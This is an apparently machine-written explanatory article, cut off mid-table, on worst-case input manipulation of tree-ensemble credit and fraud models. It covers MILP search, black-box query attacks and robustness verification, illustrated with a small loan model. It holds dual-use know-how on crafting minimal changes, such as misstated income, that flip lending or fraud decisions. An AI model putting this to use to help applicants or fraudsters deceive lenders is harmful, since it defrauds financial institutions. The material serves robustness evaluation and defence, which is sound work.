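# Worst-case manipulation of tree-ensemble models in credit scoring and fraud detection

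## How tree models score loans and payments, and who tries to change the score

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Lenders use tree ensembles to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and banks and payment processors use them to identify transactions that are probably fraudulent. Some applicants and fraudsters try to change the model's output because money depends on it. Worst-case manipulation is the most effective possible change to a model's input within stated limits, such as a cap on the total size of the change. It can be calculated mathematically without knowing how people behave. A real applicant may be unable to make that change or may never think of it, and only lending records and field studies can show what applicants actually do.

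The two common kinds of tree ensemble are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Gradient boosting made up 32% of the AI use cases that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, call it the standard solution for a highly accurate credit scorecard, though logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, remains an important reference model for regulators and industry. In their tests on 14 datasets of loan defaults, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results, ahead of boosting. These two pretrained models work from a table of past loans without further training, and their gains were largest on small or very imbalanced datasets. For card fraud, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, still describe boosted trees as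 a common choice in production.

### From leaves to a score

A decision tree sorts records by a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature, such as income, with a fixed value called the split threshold, and the record goes left or right depending on the result. After the last test, the record is in a leaf, and the tree outputs the number stored there, called the leaf value.

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a popular Python library, sets out how an algorithm grows such a tree from past cases. It tries every feature and every midpoint between neighbouring values in the data, keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed, and then repeats the search inside each group. A usual measure of mixture is Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is a class's share of the group. With two classes it is 0.5 for an even mix and 0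 for a pure group. In a classification tree the leaf value is simply a share: if 30 past borrowers landed in a leaf and 24 of them repaid, the leaf value is 0.8.

Single trees are unstable, since a small difference in the training data can produce quite a different tree. One remedy is a random forest, which grows each tree on a random sample of the records and features so that the trees differ, then averages their outputs.

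Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence, each one fitted to the errors that the sum of the earlier trees still makes. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper behind a widely used boosting library, give the formula for a leaf value:

w = −G / (H + λ)

For the training records in the leaf, G adds up the slopes of the loss function (how fast the error would grow if the score rose) and H adds up its curvatures. λ is a penalty that pulls leaf values towards zero. With the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, a record's slope is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of repayment and y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. Its curvature is p(1 − p). Suppose a leaf has 20 past borrowers, 16 of whom defaulted, at the start of training, when the model gives everyone a probability of 0.5. The defaulters add 16 × 0.5 = 8 to G and the others add 4 × (−0.5) = −2, so G is 6. H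 is 20 × 0.25 = 5. With λ = 1, the leaf value is −G/(H + λ) = −6/(5 + 1) = −1.0. The software then multiplies this by a shrinkage factor, such as 0.1, to leave room for later trees to correct the result.

For an input x, the score of the whole ensemble is

score(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x),

where f_k(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree k. For a boosted model of this kind the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of repayment and a score of 2.2 means about 90%. The lender chooses the cutoff. One that insists on a 90% chance approves only above 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 from every score puts the cutoff back at zero, where it commonly sits in the technical literature, as Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note.

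A random forest can be written in the same form, because its average is above 0.5 exactly when the sum of (leaf value − 0.5) is positive. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* says that random forests and boosted trees are the same model and differ only in how they are trained. So a method that finds manipulations in one, or proves that there are none, also works on the other.

### A small loan model

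Three trees are enough to show how such a model behaves. The inputs are yearly income in thousands and card utilisation, the percentage of the card limit that the borrower is using. Both are whole numbers.

- Tree A gives −1.0 if income is below 40, otherwise +0.6.
- Tree B gives +0.4 if utilisation is below 60%, otherwise −0.4.
- Tree C gives +0.5 if income is below 39, otherwise −0.3.

The lender approves the loan if the sum exceeds 0. An applicant with income 38 and utilisation 62 gets −1.0 from Tree A, −0.4 from Tree B and +0.5 from Tree C. The score is −0.9 and the lender refuses. With only three thresholds in the model, every possible applicant falls into one of six cells:

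| Income (thousands) | Utilisation 59% or less | Utilisation 60% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 38 or less | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 39 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| 40 or more | +0.7 | −0.1 |

The score is constant within a cell. The refused applicant can bring utilisation down from 62 to 60 and the score stays at −0.9. At 59 it jumps to −0.1, where it stays all the way down to zero. In logistic regression, by contrast, every point of utilisation shifts the score by the same small amount. The scikit-learn documentation describes a tree's predictions as piecewise constant, neither smooth nor continuous. Adding trees makes the steps smaller and more numerous. In a demonstration from a machine-learning course at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, a forest of 200 trees looks far smoother than one tree of the same depth, but its predictions still change in steps.

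The dip at income 39 looks perverse, and a lender who noticed it would probably want to remove it. Tree C's +0.5 offsets part of Tree A's penalty, but its threshold happens to be one unit lower. Boosted trees are prone to such dips because the basic training procedure doesn't prevent a higher income from lowering the score.

Most small changes to an input therefore leave the score unchanged, but a change that crosses a threshold can move it substantially. With utilisation at 59, raising income from 39 to 40 lifts the score from −0.9 to +0.7. Searches that follow the slope of the score work on neural networks but not on tree models, because the slope at the applicant's position is zero and doesn't show where the nearest useful threshold lies.

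Leaving a field blank can also change the score. Chen and Guestrin give every split a default direction, learned from the training data, for records missing that value. If a form allows blanks, someone can use them to change the path a record takes through the trees, so an auditor should include blanks among the possible inputs.

### Evasion and access to the model

Evasion changes a trained model's decision by altering an input at decision time. Corrupting the training data, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls poisoning, changes the model itself.

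In research on images, a successful evasion usually has to leave the true answer unchanged, so a doctored picture of a stop sign must still show a stop sign. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) drops that condition for tables of data and counts any change that obeys the rules of the data and that the manipulator can afford, honest or not. An applicant who pays off a card and then gets the loan has formally evaded the model, although the lender may be glad to have the customer. This definition is sensible for security work but awkward for credit, where a count of "successful evasions" can mix lies with real improvements.

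What a manipulator can do depends heavily on how much they know about the system. In the white-box case, they know everything: the training data, the kind of model, its settings and, for a tree ensemble, every threshold and leaf value. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and defends it as a way of testing a system against the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues make it deliberately, because they want a bound on the model's own weakness that doesn't depend on what the manipulator fails to know.

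In the black-box case, the manipulator can only submit inputs and see the resulting score, or just the decision. A manipulator who sees only decisions learns much less. In the small loan model, for example, an applicant with an income of 38 is refused at a utilisation of either 60 or 59, and only the score would show that 59 is better. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to succeed. A program connected to an open interface can easily send that many, but it is impractical for a person who must file a loan application each time.

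NIST calls access between white-box and black-box "grey-box". For example, a manipulator might know which features the model uses but not the thresholds. This is probably the realistic case for much of finance, where people generally know roughly which features count.

### Who the manipulators are

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, observes that manipulators in finance often work through legitimate channels, by shaping what they submit. An applicant or fraudster can alter only some features, which are called mutable. *FraudBench* treats self-reported fields and transaction details as open to influence, and credit-bureau records, a platform's internal risk scores and account history as out of reach. This division is about right for someone lying on the day of the application. But an honest borrower with six months can change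 a bureau record by paying down debt, so mutability depends on the person and the time available as well as on the field.

**The honest applicant who improves** can repay a card balance, ask for a smaller loan, earn more, or wait until an old missed payment counts for less. These changes are slow and cost money, and some of them make repayment more likely. This applicant knows general advice ("keep your utilisation low"), the lender's decision, and perhaps a few reasons for a refusal. In the small loan model, paying the card down to 59 raises the score only to −0.1, and the lender still refuses.

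For **the applicant who misstates**, the mutable features are those the form asks for and the lender does not check. These may include income, job title, housing costs or the purpose of the loan, but not utilisation if the lender takes that from a credit bureau. Typing 40 instead of 38 for income takes a second, but in the small loan model it also leads to a score of −0.1 and a refusal, as does typing 400. This applicant knows no more about the model than the honest one does, and can learn more only by applying again. A change that would flip the decision exists, but it requires altering both income and utilisation, and this applicant controls only income.

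**The intermediary** may be a broker, a car dealer who arranges finance, a paid coach, or a loan officer inside the lender. Some give honest advice and some alter the inputs, with or without the client's knowledge. Together, the intermediary and client can change everything the client could improve or misstate alone, and a loan officer may also fill in fields the client never sees. The intermediary's larger advantage is knowledge, because someone who handles hundreds of applications sees hundreds of decisions and can work out roughly where the thresholds lie. A loan officer who can see the score and edit the form before final submission has something close to the black-box access studied in the research literature.

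**The fraudster with stolen credentials** tries to pass as someone else, usually the cardholder. Fraud models tend to give suspicious payments higher scores, so the fraudster aims to stay below the cutoff. The fraudster chooses the amount, the merchant, the time and, with some effort, the device and the delivery address, but cannot change the cardholder's past spending. Many of the model's inputs are engineered features, which the processor computes from raw data, such as the number of card payments in the last 24 hours. A fraudster can raise that count by making payments but can lower it only by waiting. The fraudster learns from whether each attempt is approved or declined, and someone with many stolen cards can keep trying after many declines. Of the four adversaries, this one is the most likely to be adaptive, meaning that they change method after seeing how the system reacts.

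None of these people has white-box access, unless one of them works on the model or has stolen a copy of it.

### Distance and cost

Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure it, and most of the technical literature uses four distances. Suppose the refused applicant's income rises by 3, from 38 to 41, and utilisation falls by 4, from 62 to 58. The score becomes +0.7 and the lender approves.

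- L0 counts the features that changed, here 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, here 4.

The choice of distance measure decides which manipulation counts as the smallest. As Kantchelian and colleagues explain, minimising L0 favours changing very few features by any amount, while minimising L∞ favours changing many features a little. L1 favours small changes to few features, and L2 spreads small changes across more of them. L∞ is useless for yes-or-no features because every possible change has size 1.

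These distances came into wide use through work on images, where every input is the brightness of a pixel and "small" means that a viewer would not notice. The features of a loan application have no common unit. If the lender records income in single pounds instead of thousands, the L1 distance above goes from 7 to 3,004, though the applicant has done nothing different. Analysts can remove this dependence on units by rescaling each feature by its spread in the data, but the spread doesn't measure what it would cost the applicant to change that feature. Rescaling also doesn't help with a change of device. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a $200 payment from an Android phone and ask whether a switch to an iPhone would be imperceptible, a question with no good answer. They also doubt that imperceptibility matters, because a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector instead of $200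 benefits from a very perceptible change.

One proposal is to measure what the change costs the manipulator. In the simplest version, each feature has a cost per unit of change, and the total across all changed features must stay within the manipulator's budget. A feature that the person cannot change has an infinite cost. The cost can also differ by direction, since running up a card balance is easy but reducing it takes cash. On a card with a limit of 5,000, lowering utilisation from 62% to 58% means repaying 200. Raising income by 3,000 gives the same L1 distance whether the applicant earns the money or misstates the figure, but earning it might take a year of evening shifts, while misstating it takes a few keystrokes and carries some risk that the lender asks for payslips.

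Costs measured in money can also be compared with gains. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of a manipulation as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the manipulator goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin. If a convincing change of device costs $250, it is worth making for a $2,000 purchase but not for a $200 one, so a single budget for all transactions would describe the fraudster badly. The expected loss from getting caught can also be subtracted from the gain. Economists call it a strategic response when a person weighs cost against benefit in this way.

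The defender does not know what each change costs the manipulator. Kireev and colleagues answer that a lower bound is enough, because a model that resists a manipulator whose changes are cheap also resists one who must pay more for them. That is correct, but a very low bound is unrealistic in much the same way as plain distances. For example, if the defender assumes that a false income costs nothing and goes unchecked, almost any model that uses stated income will look weak.

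A list of prices for changing each field also leaves out the rules that link fields. In the Lending Club loan data that *FraudBench* includes, the monthly instalment follows from a repayment formula, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. An altered record that breaks such a rule is infeasible, whatever the price of the changes, and a lender can reject it before the model scores it.

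## Computing the smallest change that flips a decision

For a given ensemble and a given refused applicant, the worst-case manipulation is the approved record that lies closest to the applicant's own. If x is the applicant's record, x′ the altered one and d the chosen distance or cost, the problem is

minimise d(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x).

A fraudster faces the same problem in the other direction and needs the nearest record that scores below the cutoff. A defender can use the minimum distance to rule out attacks. If the nearest record that flips the decision is at distance 9, nobody limited to a distance of 8 can flip it by changing the inputs, however much they know about the model.

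In the small loan model, anyone can find the smallest change that flips a decision by looking at the table of six cells. In general, k thresholds on a feature cut its range into k + 1 intervals, and the number of cells is the product of the interval counts over all features. A model with 20 features and 50 thresholds on each has 51²⁰ cells, or about 10³⁴, which is too many for any computer to check one at a time.

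### Why no method is fast on every model

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding any input with a positive score, however far it is from the original, is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check by running the model on it, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-complete. Its variables are true or false, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", such as "a or not-b or c". A solution is a choice of values that makes every clause true.

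The proof turns any such puzzle into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning "true", and each clause becomes a tree with three levels of tests. A clause fails for exactly one combination of its three variables (in the example, a false, b true and c false), so exactly one leaf of its tree represents failure. In a puzzle with m clauses, that leaf has the value −m and every other leaf has the value +1. An input that satisfies every clause therefore scores m, while one that breaks any clause scores at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. Since an input has a positive score exactly when it solves the puzzle, a fast way to search tree ensembles for such inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

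Finding the smallest change is hard in an ensemble because the trees share features. In a single tree, a program can check every leaf and keep the nearest one that flips the decision. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) lists single trees among the special cases that have fast exact methods. In an ensemble, a feature value that leads to a leaf favoring the flip in one tree may rule out such leaves in another, as income does in Trees A and C of the small loan model.

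NP-completeness concerns the hardest ensembles that anyone could construct. Finding the smallest change may be much easier for a lender's model, which is trained on loan data. The theorem also doesn't protect a lender from manipulation. Anyone who has seen an approved application already has an input that passes the cutoff, and a manipulator rarely needs the exact minimum, since a change 10% larger than necessary may work just as well.

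In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, detecting glitches. A glitch is a place where a small rise in one feature makes the score drop and then recover, or rise and then fall back, like the dip at income 39 in the small loan model. They proved that detecting glitches is NP-complete even when the trees are only four levels deep. In practice, though, a commercial solver found glitches in almost every model they tried. The search for the largest glitch finished within 5,000 seconds on 10 of 15 models, and on the other five the solver returned the largest one it had found.

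### The problem as a mixed-integer linear program

Kantchelian and colleagues also provided the standard exact method, which rewrites the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can solve the MILP. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) describe this method as still the most frequently used.

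The rewriting begins with the tests. Each distinct test in the ensemble becomes a variable that equals 1 if the test holds and 0 if it doesn't, and trees that use the same threshold share a variable. The small loan model needs three:

- p₁ = 1 if income is below 39
- p₂ = 1 if income is below 40
- q = 1 if utilisation is below 60

The refused applicant, with income 38 and utilisation 62, has p₁ = 1, p₂ = 1 and q = 0.

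The solver needs constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values. An income below 39 is also below 40, so we add the ordering constraint p₁ ≤ p₂. Without it, the solver could set p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which would mean an income below 39 but not below 40. With utilisation unchanged, this combination would score +0.7, and the solver would return a flip that no record can produce.

Leaf variables then record where the input ends up in each tree. Every leaf has a variable between 0 and 1, and within a tree they add up to 1. Further constraints connect them to the tests. Take a two-level tree that first tests whether income is below 40 and, if it is, whether utilisation is below 60. Let l₁ be the leaf where both tests hold, l₂ the leaf where only the income test holds, and l₃ the leaf for incomes of 40 or more. The constraints are

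l₁ + l₂ = p₂,  l₃ = 1 − p₂,  l₁ ≤ q ≤ 1 − l₂.

If p₂ = 1 and q = 0, then l₁ must be 0, so l₂ must be 1. If p₂ = 0, then l₁ and l₂ are both 0 and q can take either value, which is correct because the record never reaches the utilisation test. Once the test variables are whole numbers, the leaf variables are too, so Kantchelian and colleagues let the solver treat the leaf variables as continuous, which speeds up the search.

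Each tree in the small loan model has only one test, so its output follows directly from one variable. Tree A gives 0.6 − 1.6p₂, Tree B gives −0.4 + 0.8q and Tree C gives −0.3 + 0.8p₁. The sum must exceed 0 for the lender to approve, which gives the misclassification constraint:

0.8p₁ − 1.6p₂ + 0.8q > 0.1

Finally, the objective converts the variables back into a distance. Since the score is constant within a cell, the best record in a cell is the one nearest the applicant. For an applicant whose income is 38, the income change is 0 if income stays below 39, 1 if it becomes 39, and 2 if it becomes 40. The expression 2 − p₁ − p₂ equals this change. Utilisation must fall by 3, from 62 to 59, for q to become 1, so it adds 3q. The L1 distance is therefore 2 − p₁ − p₂ + 3q.

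### Solving the small loan model

The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. It can then satisfy the misclassification constraint at a distance of about 2.375 by setting p₁ = p₂ = 0 and q to just over 0.125. A record must either pass or fail a test, so this solution does not correspond to a real record. The distance is still a valid lower bound, because restoring the requirement cannot make the minimum smaller.

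The solver then splits the problem into two cases. With q = 0, no values of p₁ and p₂ satisfy the constraints. With q = 1, the lower bound is about 3.25, at p₁ = p₂ = 0.875. These values are fractional, so the solver splits again, this time on p₂. With p₂ = 1, there is no solution. With p₂ = 0, the ordering constraint makes p₁ = 0 as well, and the distance is 5. No other cases remain, so 5 is the minimum. In a large model, the solver saves most of its time by discarding any case whose lower bound is above the smallest distance it has found so far.

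The smallest change that flips the decision gives an income of 40 and a utilisation of 59, with a score of +0.7. Using a different distance changes only the objective. In the last row below, each thousand of change in income adds 3 to the distance, and each percentage point of change in utilisation adds 1.

| Measure | Objective | Value at the cheapest flip |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 − p₁ + q | 2 |
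| L1 | 2 − p₁ − p₂ + 3q | 5 |
| L2, squared | 4 − p₁ − 3p₂ + 9q | 13 |
| L∞ | b, where b ≥ 2 − p₁ − p₂ and b ≥ 3q | 3 |
| Cost | 6 − 3p₁ − 3p₂ + 3q | 9 |

All five measures lead to the same record because the lender approves only one of the six cells. If the lender lowered the cutoff to −0.5, a score of −0.1 would be enough, and the applicant could reach it by changing one feature. Under L1, the smaller change would be raising income to 40, a distance of 2, rather than lowering utilisation to 59, a distance of 3. Under the cost measure, the utilisation change would be smaller, at 3 compared with 6 for the income change.

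Extra constraints restrict the solver to feasible inputs. For example, many models use one-hot encoding, which stores a category such as housing as a set of yes-or-no features (rents, owns, has a mortgage), exactly one of which must be "yes". If each feature has a test variable that equals 1 for "no", the variables for K categories must add up to K − 1. Without this constraint, the solver might return an applicant who belongs to all three housing categories or to none.

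Rules that link numerical fields need additional variables for the values themselves. The rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts is linear, so it can be added directly. The loan repayment formula is harder to include because it is linear in the loan amount only when the interest rate and term are fixed. An analyst can hold both constant or run the program separately for each combination of rate and term.

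Constraints can also describe what a particular person controls. If an applicant can misstate income but not utilisation, q is fixed at 0 and the misclassification constraint becomes 0.8p₁ − 1.6p₂ > 0.1. The solver finds that no allowed values of p₁ and p₂ satisfy it, so this applicant cannot get the loan by misstating income alone.

### The 2016 digit test and the time exact search takes

Kantchelian and colleagues first applied their program to models that told handwritten 2s from 6s. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25% of the test images, and a random forest misclassified 0.20%. A neural network did about as well, but logistic regression was much worse, at 1.5%. The researchers then took 100 images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would flip a model's decision. The two tree ensembles were the least robust under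 all four distances, and negligible changes under L1 and L2 were enough to flip their decisions.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because the solver found the exact smallest change for the trees and logistic regression, while the neural network and a support vector machine required approximate searches that may return a larger change than necessary. This may explain some of the trees' apparent disadvantage against those two models, including the support vector machine, which appeared hardest to flip. The trees' disadvantage against logistic regression is real, since both figures are exact. But the result is mainly of historical interest for lending, because pixels can vary independently and be changed at no expense.

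Exact search times vary enormously between models. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.013 seconds per record on a boosted model with 4 trees and 52 minutes on one with 300 trees, trained on particle-physics data. At 52 minutes each, 10,000 refused applications would take almost a year. In tests by Kantchelian and colleagues, the solver was still running after a day on one boosted model trained to resist manipulation.

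### Faster searches

Faster methods do not guarantee that the change they find is the smallest one that flips the decision. Any change they find does flip it, so the size of that change is an upper bound on the minimum. If they find none, such a change may still exist.

**Coordinate descent** repeatedly makes the single-feature change that raises the score most, stopping when the decision flips. In the small loan model, the refused applicant starts at −0.9. Either raising income to 40 or lowering utilisation to 59 brings the score to −0.1, so the method makes one of these changes, then the other, and reaches +0.7. It skips over the dip at 39 because it considers every interval of a feature, including distant ones. It can fail when two changes raise the score only if made together.

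The slow part is finding the best single change. Kantchelian and colleagues use symbolic prediction to avoid running the whole model once for every threshold it contains, which would be slow with thousands of trees. The program sends a partly unspecified record down each tree, following every branch that the applicant's record could reach with at most one feature changed. At each leaf, it stores which feature had to change, to what interval, and by how much the tree's output changed. Adding up these output changes across the trees for each feature and interval gives the best single change, with each node visited no more than once. For a model with n nodes, the running time grows roughly as n log n.

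**Leaf-tuple search**, from Zhang and colleagues, starts with a record that already gets the desired decision and moves it towards the applicant's own record. The method describes a record by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. At each step, it considers tuples that differ from the current one in just one leaf, discards those that no record could produce or that lose the desired decision, and moves to the remaining tuple closest to the applicant's record.

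Suppose the search in the small loan model starts from an approved applicant with income 55 and utilisation 30. The nearest record with the same three leaves has income 40 and utilisation 59. To get closer, the search could switch Tree B's leaf by raising utilisation to 60 or more, but the score would be −0.1. It could switch Tree A's leaf by lowering income to 39, but the score would be −0.9. It cannot switch Tree C's leaf alone, because an income below 39 would also change Tree A's leaf. The search therefore stops, in this case at the true minimum.

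On larger models the approximate search can stop too early, so the software starts it from 20 random points and makes small random jumps when it gets stuck. On the particle-physics model it still took only 0.036 seconds per record, against 52 minutes for the exact search, and the two searches found the same average change to three decimal places.

The table gives the average L∞ change that each method needed to flip a standard boosted model's decision, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. The last three methods are black-box searches.

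| Data | Exact minimum | Leaf-tuple search | Cube (sees scores) | HopSkipJump (sees decisions) | SignOPT (sees decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Forest cover | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Particle physics | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Digits | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |

On the digit images, which have 784 features, SignOPT overestimated the smallest change by a factor of almost 14, and even leaf-tuple search was off by a factor of two. The errors were much smaller on the other three datasets, which have between 8 and 54 features. Credit data are closer to those three in number of features, but none of the datasets tested concerned lending.

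Reusing earlier solutions speeds up the search when there are many records to check. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that flips of the same model tend to change the same few features. They examined 10,000 flips each for a digit model and a web-spam model. For each model, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the flips. Their method first solves a few hundred cases and counts how often each feature changed, then lets the search alter only the features that changed most often. Holding the other features constant makes many branches unreachable, so the program can remove them.

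Any flip that this pruned search finds also works on the full model, but the search can miss flips that exist. In the small loan model, for example, it would find no flip if income were held at 38, although one exists. The pruned search missed an existing flip in 6.4% of cases on average and in 11.8% at worst. To avoid these misses, a mixed version tries the pruned search briefly and runs the full search if that fails.

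For boosted models, the full MILP search took between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours per 10,000 records, depending on the dataset. Pruning made it 2.4 to 6.6 times faster, and the mixed version was 1.6 to 5.5 times faster. The largest speedup, a factor of 36, came from combining pruning with Veritas, an approximate graph search, on a random forest.

Random forests were generally slower to search in these tests, and the full MILP search reached a six-hour limit on six of ten datasets. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite on the particle-physics data, where exact search took 21 seconds for a forest and 52 minutes for a boosted model with the same number of trees. The training settings probably affect search time more than the type of ensemble does.

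The list of frequently changed features may be as useful to a lender as the time saved. If most flips of refused applications involve changing stated income, checking income would block many of them.

### Black-box searches

The searches so far, apart from the last three in the table, need white-box access. Score-based black-box methods try a change and keep it if the score moves in the right direction. Cube does this by randomly moving a few features at a time to the edge of the allowed range. If a change helps but doesn't flip the decision on its own, such as lowering utilisation to 59 in the small loan model, the search can keep it and try further changes from there.

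Decision-based methods cannot detect such partial progress, so they usually start from a record that already has the desired decision and move it back towards the original. Suppose someone knows that an applicant with income 55 and utilisation 30 got a loan. They query a record about halfway between that one and the refused applicant's, with income 47 and utilisation 46, and the lender approves it. They then keep halving the remaining distance. The lender approves income 42 with utilisation 54, then 40 with 58, but refuses 39 with 60. These four queries have found a flip at an L1 distance of 6 from the original, close to the minimum of 5.

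HopSkipJump combines this kind of halving with random probes around the boundary between approval and refusal to find which way to move along it. It needs far more queries than the example, between 100 and 632 per round in tests by Zhang and colleagues. These methods also tend to get stuck on tree models. The boundary of a tree ensemble is made of flat faces and right-angled corners, so the path to a better point may first lead away from the original record, and a method that accepts only improvements won't take that path.

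A manipulator can also search without querying the target, by training a substitute model on similar data and hoping that a change that flips the substitute's decision will flip the target's too. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests a random forest this way, using changes designed to fool a neural network. This test may fairly represent an outsider with no access to the forest, but it is a poor estimate of the worst case because the search doesn't use the forest's own thresholds.

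### Why small probes mislead

Many black-box methods for neural networks estimate the slope of the score by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the score changes. On a tree model, this gives either no information or the wrong information. For the refused applicant, lowering utilisation from 62 to 61 leaves the score at −0.9, so utilisation seems irrelevant. Raising income from 38 to 39 lowers the score to −1.7, so a higher income seems harmful. A method based on these results would leave utilisation unchanged, which doesn't help, and lower the applicant's income, which needs to rise.

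An evaluator who uses such a method may mistake an ineffective search for a robust model. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how large this error can be. They trained XGBoost models and random forests on four cybersecurity datasets and attacked them with three black-box methods, HopSkipJump, ZOO and Square Attack. ZOO estimates slopes from small changes to the input, while Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error.

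Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy under attack as the L∞ budget grows from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. A model unaffected by attacks would have an index equal to its normal accuracy. The table shows two of the datasets, phishing websites and network intrusions.

| Data and model | Normal accuracy | Index under ZOO | Index under HopSkipJump | Index under Square Attack |
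|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Intrusion, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Intrusion, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |

The phishing XGBoost model appears almost perfectly robust, and more robust than the forest, when tested only with ZOO. It is far weaker than the forest under Square Attack, so someone using ZOO to choose between them would have picked the wrong one.

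A lack of queries does not explain ZOO's failure, because on the phishing data it used 980 per record at each budget, while Square Attack used 150. When Rajhans and Khawarev increased ZOO's steps from 20 to 200, the index for the phishing XGBoost model did not change. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost also appeared on all four datasets, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 over five random splits of the data. ZOO worked somewhat better on random forests, perhaps because averaging many trees makes the model's output change in smaller, more frequent steps.

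The Square Attack figures are not the true worst case either. An exact search might find smaller changes that flip the decision, which would lower the index further. But the attacks changed each feature independently, without checking whether the resulting record could exist. Many of the phishing features are yes-or-no, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations turns them into fractions. A real manipulator has to produce a feasible input, so might do worse than Square Attack did.

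Tree ensembles have no usable slope, and some designers still treat this as a defence. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a proposal for a network intrusion detector, gives it as one reason for adding boosted trees to a group of models. The trees defeat searches that follow a slope, but not random search or leaf-tuple search. An evaluator can check whether a search is too weak by running the exact MILP on a small sample of records and comparing the sizes of the changes each method finds to flip the decision.

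## Proving that no change within a budget works

A failed search proves little, because a better one might succeed. A successful search gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that works, and that bound may be far too high. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on a boosted web-spam model with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. A black-box search that saw only the model's decisions needed an average change of 0.027, about 35 times the exact minimum of 0.00076. If that search had failed at a budget of 0.01, an evaluator might have wrongly declared the model safe.

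Robustness verification proves that no change within a budget alters the decision, so the budget is a lower bound on the smallest change that does. The mixed-integer program gives the exact minimum, but it can take an hour per record. A lower bound usually takes much less time to compute, and it is often enough. If a lender worries about changes of up to 2 units and a verifier proves that changes of up to 2.5 units don't alter the decision, the lender doesn't need to know that the true minimum is 3.

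Most verifiers fix a budget and look for the highest score that any record within it can reach. If that score is below the cutoff for a refused applicant, no change within the budget can reverse the refusal. An overestimate of the score proves the same thing if it is also below the cutoff. The software repeats the test with larger or smaller budgets to find the largest one at which it can prove the decision stable, and Chen and colleagues use ten of these steps. Verified accuracy is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly and whose classification the verifier proves cannot change within the budget. Chen and colleagues reached a verified accuracy of 78% at a budget of 0.2 on a 200-tree digit model trained to resist manipulation.

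### Leaf boxes in a single tree

A single tree is easy to verify exactly. The set of all records that end at a given leaf is a box, described by one interval per feature. To find the box, the software starts at the top of the tree with unlimited intervals and narrows one of them at each test on the way to the leaf.

Take the two-level tree from the previous section, which tests whether income is below 40 and, if it is, whether utilisation is below 60. Suppose a lender used this tree alone, with these decisions:

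- income below 40 and utilisation below 60: approve
- income below 40 and utilisation 60 or more: refuse
- income 40 or more, any utilisation: approve

On each feature, the distance from a record to a box is zero if the record's value lies inside the box's interval, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearest value inside. Under L∞, the applicant with income 38 and utilisation 62 is 3 units from the first box and 2 from the third, so the smallest change that flips the decision is 2. The program visits each node once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. Other distances combine the gaps with a different formula, but the method is otherwise the same.

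### Which leaves a record can reach together

In an ensemble, a record reaches one leaf in every tree, and the verifier has to determine which combinations of leaves are possible. In the three-tree loan model, if each input can move by up to 2 units, income can be anything from 36 to 40 and utilisation anything from 60 to 64.

| Tree | Leaves within reach | Best leaf |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 (income 36 to 39), +0.6 (income 40) | +0.6 |
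| B | −0.4 (utilisation 60 to 64) | −0.4 |
| C | +0.5 (income 36 to 38), −0.3 (income 39 or 40) | +0.5 |

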